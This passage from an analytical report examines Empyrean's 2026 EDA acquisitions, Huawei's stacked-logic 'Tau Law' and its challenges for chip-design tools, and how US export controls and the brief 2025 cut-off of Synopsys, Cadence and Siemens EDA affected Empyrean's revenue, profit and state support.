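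Empyrean then made three digital deals in the autumn of 2026. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) links the company's latest deals to gaps in verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation.

On 30 September, Empyrean signed an agreement to buy 6.90% of 芯行纪 for 149 million yuan, payable in three instalments. The deal had not closed when it was announced in October. As 杳 pointed out, the money goes to an existing shareholder, so it does not fund 芯行纪's research. 芯行纪 makes AmazeSys, which Empyrean describes as China's first entirely self-developed placement-and-routing tool. The company says well-known Chinese chip designers have tested the tool, but it did not name them or the process node. Empyrean already held 7.13% of 亿方联创, another developer in the field.

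On 1 November Empyrean announced a plan to take control of Easy-Logic (奇捷科技), whose logic-optimisation tools improve a network of gates after synthesis. The tools can also limit the disruption from late changes by finding a small repair that leaves the rest of the layout alone. Empyrean would pay 219 million yuan for 50.38% of the company, raising its stake to 73.87%, according to *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天，拟出资不超2.2亿元控股“专精特新中小企业”奇捷科技* (张, 2026). The price values Easy-Logic at about 434 million yuan, or 13 times its 2025 revenue. Easy-Logic has nearly 100 customers and lost 19 million yuan in 2025. The parties had not yet signed the agreement when Empyrean announced the plan.

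Empyrean and a Greater Bay Area investment fund completed a third deal on 13 November, announcing the merger of S2C (思尔芯) and 亚科鸿禹 into HyperS2C (新禹思). S2C brings 21 years of work on verification, including prototyping systems that run a design on reprogrammable chips, and 亚科鸿禹 brings hardware emulation. 王 (2026) reported in *AI算力需求爆发催生EDA产业整合潮再起* that Empyrean and a state fund led a 500-million-yuan capital increase. The Chinese processor maker Phytium has used the prototyping systems for years, according to IT之家's *华大九天联合大湾区基金完成国产数字前端 EDA 专业化整合* (2026). This is better evidence that the systems work than HyperS2C's 205 patents.

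HyperS2C is operating, but Empyrean does not own it. In October Empyrean planned to put 150 million yuan and its indirect 7.78% holding in S2C into 亚科鸿禹, in which it already held shares, to help bring about the merger. Its direct and indirect holdings in 亚科鸿禹 would then total 15.72%, according to 每日经济新闻's *华大九天：拟以1.5亿元及所持思尔芯7.78%股权增资亚科鸿禹* (2026). In August it had also committed 91 million yuan to a fund alongside the same Greater Bay Area investor. Empyrean's filing (华大九天, 2026) shows that CEC holds 30% of that fund's manager, so the same state group backs several of the parties.

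The three autumn deals would cost about 518 million yuan in cash, more than the 411 million that Empyrean spent on R&D in the first half of 2026. Empyrean would gain control only of Easy-Logic. 杳 argues that minority stakes do not give Empyrean control of source code, release schedules or customer support, all of which it would need to turn separate products into one flow. This objection is especially serious for placement and routing, because the router has to share its timing calculations with almost every other tool. Licensing and joint development agreements could achieve the same thing without ownership, but Empyrean has published no terms showing that it has secured them. But developing a competitive router from nothing would take many years, and the two minority stakes would at least give Empyrean a choice of partners.

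### Huawei's Tau Law and stacked logic

Huawei has proposed a way to make faster chips without smaller transistors, which would change what design tools have to do. Its "Tau Scaling Law", introduced in late May 2026, is more an engineering programme than a law. Tau (τ) is the usual symbol for the time a circuit takes to respond, and Huawei proposes to measure progress by shorter signal times rather than smaller features. 科创板日报's *华为黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具* (2026) reported that Huang Yu, Huawei's chief EDA scientist, described improvements at four levels, from individual transistors to racks of linked computers.

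LogicFolding, the part that matters most for EDA, splits a flat circuit into layers and stacks them, which shortens the wires. A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so its delay grows with the square of the length. Suppose a 1 mm wire has a resistance of 1 kiloohm and a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads. Its delay is about half the product, or 100 ps. If designers fold the circuit into two layers, each with half the area, the sides shrink to 71% of their original length. If the wire shrinks in proportion, its delay falls to 50 ps, plus a little for the vertical connection. The reduction is nearly 10% of a 500 ps clock cycle.

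Huawei aims to reach the equivalent of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 without the advanced lithography machines that US sanctions keep from China, according to *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026). Its chips would match the transistor density and performance of a 1.4 nm process, but their transistors would be larger.

Stacking complicates every step of the digital flow. The placement program has to choose each cell's layer as well as its position. A timing path may cross two layers from different wafers, one of which was manufactured fast and the other slow. Five process corners for each layer make 25 combinations instead of five, so the 45 simulation runs in the earlier amplifier example would become 225. Heat from one layer also slows the cells in the other, and current for the far layer has to pass through the near one.

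Liu told Yang that this work requires almost unlimited capacity and a single database underneath all the tools. He said that Empyrean had unified its data, rebuilt its software architecture and released a true-3D design and verification package. He also said that customers had taped out chips with the package, but gave no details of the chips. Empyrean has also extended Argus to check stacked layouts. Cao reported that Peking University researchers presented a prototype 3D design tool a day after Huawei's announcement.

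Supporters think this new kind of design gives Chinese EDA companies an opening, because foreign suppliers' long experience with flat chips counts for less. Chen Wen, deputy secretary-general of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has argued that Chinese firms need not copy everything their foreign rivals built over decades and can develop their own approach to packaging and system simulation, 王 reported. Huawei is also an unusually good customer for these companies because it designs advanced chips, has the money to test immature tools, and has few alternatives.

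The analysts in Cao's article expect Chinese suppliers to have difficulty breaking the American firms' dominance. Huang himself called EDA tools the Tau Law's biggest challenge. Caution is reasonable because each layer of a stacked chip still needs placement, routing and accurate timing, so a weakness in flat design carries over to 3D. Synopsys and Cadence also sell 3D design tools. Manufacturing may limit the gains too. If 80% of the chips on each of two wafers work and the factory bonds them without sorting, only 64% of the pairs will work.

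Huawei has nevertheless produced evidence that Chinese tools can work together. At its innovation forum in Beijing on 24 November 2026, He Qing, chairman of the Hangzhou EDA company Phlexing (行芯科技), said that Huawei had linked several Chinese suppliers' programs into one tool chain and tested it on a real chip project. He called it the industry's first successful integration of a domestic chain, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). Phlexing contributes GloryEX, which extracts the resistance and capacitance of wires, and GloryBolt, which checks the power supply.

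Huawei and Phlexing started developing joint PDKs in 2024, added 27 product functions in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and plan another 30 for 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026). Their work also covers stacked chips. But He is a supplier describing his own product, and neither report identifies the chip, its node, or the steps that still used foreign software, or states whether a factory made the chip. Passing data through a chain of tools on a real project is an achievement, but it is much easier than producing a competitive chip with them.

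Neither report names Empyrean as a participant. Empyrean may well have supplied some of the other tools, but Huawei did the integration, and Huawei developed extraction and power signoff with a company whose tools compete directly with Empyrean's RCExplorer and HimaEMIR. China's first complete advanced digital flow may therefore come from a large chip designer that combines the best tools from many suppliers, including Empyrean.

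## What have US export controls done to Empyrean and its market?

US export controls make Empyrean's work harder, but they also restrict its rivals. Since December 2024 the company has needed a licence to buy American goods, software and technology. Other controls limit what Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA can sell in China, which should bring Empyrean customers. Investors and brokers expected a windfall in 2025, when the US briefly cut off all three rivals' sales there, but Empyrean's accounts for that year don't show one.

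### What the Entity List stops Empyrean from buying

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, put eight Empyrean companies on the Entity List on 2 December 2024. They are the Beijing parent, its subsidiaries in Chengdu, Guangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Xi'an, and Empyrean Korea. BIS said in *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List; Removals From the Validated End-User* (2024) that they help develop or produce chips for military use. It gave the same reason for more than 100 other companies, and its notice contains no evidence specific to Empyrean.

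Suppliers now need a licence to send Empyrean anything that falls under US export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement covers ordinary items, such as an American server, as well as advanced technology.

The listing restricts sales to Empyrean but not sales by it, so a chip designer in China, South Korea or even the US can still buy its ALPS simulator. The listing also doesn't freeze Empyrean's assets or stop investors from buying its shares. BIS did not apply a harsher version of the listing to Empyrean, which would have extended the licence requirement to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology. It applied that version to nine of the 140 companies it added that day and to seven already on the list, including the foundry SMIC.

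Empyrean's most visible response was CEC taking control of its board a week later. In its annual report summary, 华大九天 (2026) wrote that it was gradually ending its reliance on key foreign technologies and now controlled the data foundation beneath its tools. It didn't say which foreign products it had replaced.

### Where Empyrean is still exposed

Empyrean is clearly vulnerable to controls on GPUs because it sells simulators that run on them. Programmers usually write such software for Nvidia's chips. Customers can run it on any GPUs they are allowed to own, but Empyrean needs recent GPUs to develop and test it. The company can keep using its existing hardware or adapt its programs to Chinese chips, though adapting them takes engineers away from other work. It has at least one domestic hardware supplier. Its audited accounts list 38 million yuan of equipment bought from 中电长城科技, another CEC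 company, but don't identify the equipment.

American software is a smaller problem in some respects, since US export rules generally don't cover published open-source code. Compatibility is a harder problem because most chip designers use tools from several suppliers. Empyrean's tools have to exchange files with those of Cadence and Synopsys, but Empyrean can't obtain new American versions to test against without a licence. OpenAccess, a widely used database for analog designs, also originated at Cadence, which is probably one reason Empyrean puts so much emphasis on having its own data foundation.

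Foreign foundries can still share process data with Empyrean if the data contains no US-controlled technology. But they depend on American equipment, so they have good reason to be cautious. ALPS was certified down to 4 nm in mid-2025 and still had no certification for a newer process in April 2026, although Samsung and TSMC had moved on to 3 nm and 2 nm. The listing may have contributed to the delay, but foundry certification is slow anyway.

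Foreign customers may also be cautious. DIGITIMES's *News tagged Empyrean Technology* includes a February 2025 report that the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix was reviewing its use of Chinese EDA software because of possible US restrictions. The Entity List didn't require SK Hynix to stop using the software, but technical support can create a legal problem. An engineer may need an export licence to send Empyrean a design file that crashes its software if the file contains US-controlled technology.

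Empyrean still had some foreign business a year after its listing. At the end of 2025, customers owed it the equivalent of 50 million yuan in dollars and South Korean won, about 9% of the total owed to it. Only 2 million yuan of that was in won. Unpaid bills are a rough guide to sales, but they suggest that Empyrean had few sales to lose in South Korea.

### Does the listing cover newly bought companies?

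BIS lists companies by name, and its December 2024 notice did not name seven of the 14 subsidiaries in Empyrean's 2025 accounts. The seven unnamed subsidiaries include XinDA in Hong Kong, new companies in Tianjin and Chongqing, and a software sales company in California. The Guangzhou subsidiary changed its name to Wuhan Huada Jiutian in 2025, but it is the same company and presumably still on the list.

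Before September 2025, an unlisted subsidiary could import American goods for its own use, as long as it didn't pass them to its listed parent. That month BIS issued its "affiliates rule", which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Six weeks later the US suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

That suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Unless Washington extended it, the rule is back in force and covers all seven unnamed subsidiaries. It would also cover Easy-Logic, the logic-optimisation company in which Empyrean plans to raise its stake to 73.87%. Empyrean announced that plan on 1 November.

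Empyrean's stakes in the placement-and-routing developers 芯行纪 and 亿方联创 are about 7% each, far too small to trigger the rule on their own. The rule adds together the stakes of all listed shareholders, so others could still bring either company's total to 50%. Below that level, these partners can keep buying American hardware and software, though nothing suggests that Empyrean chose small stakes for this reason.

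### What its American rivals can sell in China

The first control aimed specifically at EDA software, which BIS announced in August 2022, was narrow. It required a licence for software specially designed for gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, but left tools for older transistors on sale. Samsung uses gate-all-around transistors from its 3 nm process onward and TSMC from 2 nm. No Chinese foundry was mass-producing them, so the rule mainly affected Chinese companies that hoped to design chips for those two foundries.

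The restrictions of May 2025 were far broader. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) describes the letters that BIS sent to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Cadence's letter required a licence for EDA software and technology in two broad export categories whenever a party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS normally uses such letters to restrict sales to particular buyers, but this time it treated the whole of China as a military risk.

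The letters came with little warning. On 28 May, Synopsys reaffirmed its annual forecast and told investors that it had heard nothing from BIS, according to Finviz's *Synopsys (SNPS) Halts Guidance After BIS China Export Notice*. It received its letter on 29 May and suspended the forecast (Synopsys, 2025). BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, after 34 days, and Synopsys began restoring its Chinese customers' access (Synopsys, 2025).

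Kirkland & Ellis had linked the letters to US negotiations with China over rare-earth minerals and suggested that the restrictions might end if tensions eased. After China later tightened its rare-earth controls, President Trump threatened on 10 October 2025 to restrict exports of "any and all critical software" from 1 November. The threat lapsed when he and President Xi agreed on a truce on 30 October.

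### What stops working in a cut-off

Under the May letters, customers in China could keep using software they had already installed, but Kirkland & Ellis noted that updates, patches and other services had to stop. Customers also couldn't buy new licences without BIS approval.

Installed software needs a key file, which unlocks it for a set number of users until a set date. A companion rule to the December 2024 listings set out the export controls on these keys, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024). A new key needs an export licence if the software it unlocks needs one, so a supplier can't get around a cut-off by renewing old copies.

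How much a customer suffers depends on its project. A team finishing a 28 nm chip, with a stable PDK and two years left on its license keys, might barely notice. A team working on a new process is in more trouble, because the foundry may revise its layout rules and require a newer version of the checking tool, which the team can't get.

Licences usually last three to five years, according to Orient Securities (2025) in *“自研+并购”铸就国产EDA龙头崛起之路*. If expiry dates are spread evenly, only 2–3% of licences would have expired during the 34-day cut-off. In a year-long cut-off, 20–33% would expire.

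### Did Empyrean gain from the cut-off?

In mid-June 2025, with the restrictions in force, Orient Securities forecast that Empyrean's revenue would grow by 39.8% that year to 1.709 billion yuan. It actually grew by 8.4%, to 1.325 billion. By the end of October, Huatai Securities (2025), in *盈利暂时承压，EDA 全流程进展顺利*, had cut its own forecast by 16.8% to 1.565 billion, which was still 240 million too high.

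Empyrean also missed the 2025 revenue target of about 1.6 billion yuan that it had to reach for its staff share awards to vest in full. The company had set that target before the cut-off.

Empyrean's share price is little evidence of a windfall either. The stock closed at 117.66 yuan on 13 June 2025, two weeks into the cut-off, up 1.1% from a month earlier but down 4.3% from a week earlier. By 30 October 2026 it had fallen to 86.17 yuan.

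There is no sign of a rush of orders. Empyrean's annual report summary mentions no contract won because of the cut-off. Advance payments from customers fell from 49 million yuan at the end of 2024 to 44 million a year later, and to 39 million by March 2026. These figures aren't conclusive, since many customers pay on or after delivery. Another Chinese supplier, the hardware-emulation company 亚科鸿禹, had revenue of 71 million yuan in both 2024 and 2025.

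The table shows Empyrean's results by quarter. Some 2026 figures come from subtracting earlier quarters from the totals that 张 reported.

| Quarter | Revenue, million yuan | Change on a year earlier | Net profit, million yuan | Net profit without one-off items, million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 234 | +10% | 9.7 | −0.4 |
| Q2 2025 | 267 | about +16% | −6.6 | −18.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 303 | +1.16% | 6.0 | −3.5 |
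| Q4 2025 | 520 | about +9% | 51.9 | 12.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 257 | +9.65% | −73.0 | −83.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 309 | about +16% | 27.9 | 18.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 394 | +29.82% | 72.0 | 34.2 |

Empyrean's sales were fairly good in the second quarter of 2025, but that quarter included only a month of the cut-off. Li reported in *Empyrean Technology's revenue climbs, but profit plunges 92% in EDA spending squeeze* that revenue rose 13% in the first half of the year, yet profit collapsed. Revenue hardly grew in the third quarter, when any immediate switching to Empyrean should have shown up.

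Empyrean's revenue growth has slowed every year since 2020 as US controls tightened, which is further evidence against the idea that the controls have driven its growth. Revenue grew by 61% in 2020, 40% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 27% in 2023, 21% in 2024 and 8.4% in 2025. Growth was fastest before the US restricted EDA sales to China as a whole. Growing companies often slow down, so this doesn't prove that the controls hurt Empyrean.

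### Profit without state support

Empyrean made a pre-tax profit of 63 million yuan in 2025. Its accounts for that year include 149 million of government support, of which 51 million was refunded value-added tax and most of the rest was grants for EDA projects. Without this support it would have lost 86 million before tax, compared with 46 million in 2024.

By the usual measure, profit without one-off items, Empyrean's 2025 loss was much smaller, at 9.8 million yuan. This measure still includes 88 million yuan of support, because Empyrean treats the tax refunds and some of the project grants as a regular part of its business.

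Share awards to staff, by contrast, reduced Empyrean's reported profit in 2025. They cost 145 million yuan but used no cash. Excluding both the awards and the state support gives a pre-tax profit of about 59 million yuan. But share awards are part of what Empyrean pays its engineers, so the business was not really profitable without state support.

Empyrean's results improved in the third quarter of 2026, when it made a profit of 34 million yuan excluding one-off items. On the same measure, it still lost 31 million yuan over the first nine months. Subsidies made up 53 million of the 58 million yuan in one-off gains over those nine months.

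### Is the windfall just late?

Supporters of the windfall theory can argue that 2025 was too early for the extra orders to appear. A customer alarmed in June 2025 would first have to test Empyrean's tools, perhaps for a year or more, and might then wait for its American licences to expire, so most orders would arrive between 2026 and 2028. The 29.82% growth in the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with that timetable.

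That quarter's growth is less impressive because the same quarter a year earlier was weak. Revenue was 31% higher than in the third quarter of 2024, or about 15% a year, which is slower than Empyrean's growth before the cut-off. Services also drove its growth in the first half of 2026, while software sales rose by less than 5%. If customers are switching from Synopsys or Cadence, software sales should eventually grow faster.

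Synopsys and Cadence together earn $1.3–1.5 billion a year in China that Empyrean could compete for. The range depends on China's share of Synopsys's annual revenue, which Finviz put at roughly 12% and Synopsys's 2024 annual report puts at about 16%. Cadence reported 12% for 2024. Empyrean's revenue grew by about $14 million in 2025, so even if all of that growth came from the two companies' customers, Empyrean took only about 1% of their Chinese sales.

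This small share is consistent with either a slow switch or no switch. The rivals' sales in China also vary for other reasons. China's share of Cadence's revenue fell from 17% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, before BIS sent any letters. The delay argument is reasonable, but only one good quarter supports it so far.

### Do controls slow Chinese chip design or help Chinese tools?

Export controls can both hurt Chinese chip designers and help Empyrean, but the harm comes sooner. Losing access to American design software harms designers of advanced chips within months, because they need updates and no Chinese supplier can replace the full set of American tools. Their chips would arrive later, or be larger and use more power. Empyrean would need years to benefit, and the Entity List makes its own development harder in the meantime.

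Export controls may create demand for Chinese design tools because customers fear further controls. A company that could suddenly lose its design tools has good reason to pay for a second supplier, even one with worse tools. Huawei, on the Entity List since 2019, went much further and linked several Chinese suppliers' programs into its own tool chain.

How long an export control lasts probably matters more to Empyrean than how much software it covers. China's Panda system lost its market in the 1990s after Western embargoes ended. Huawei had no prospect of getting its American tools back, but most Chinese chip designers got theirs back after 34 days in 2025. A permanent cut-off would seriously damage Chinese chip design for several years and give Empyrean customers it could not otherwise win. The 2025 cut-off was too short to do much damage or bring Empyrean many customers, and Empyrean remained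 on the Entity List when its rivals resumed selling in China.
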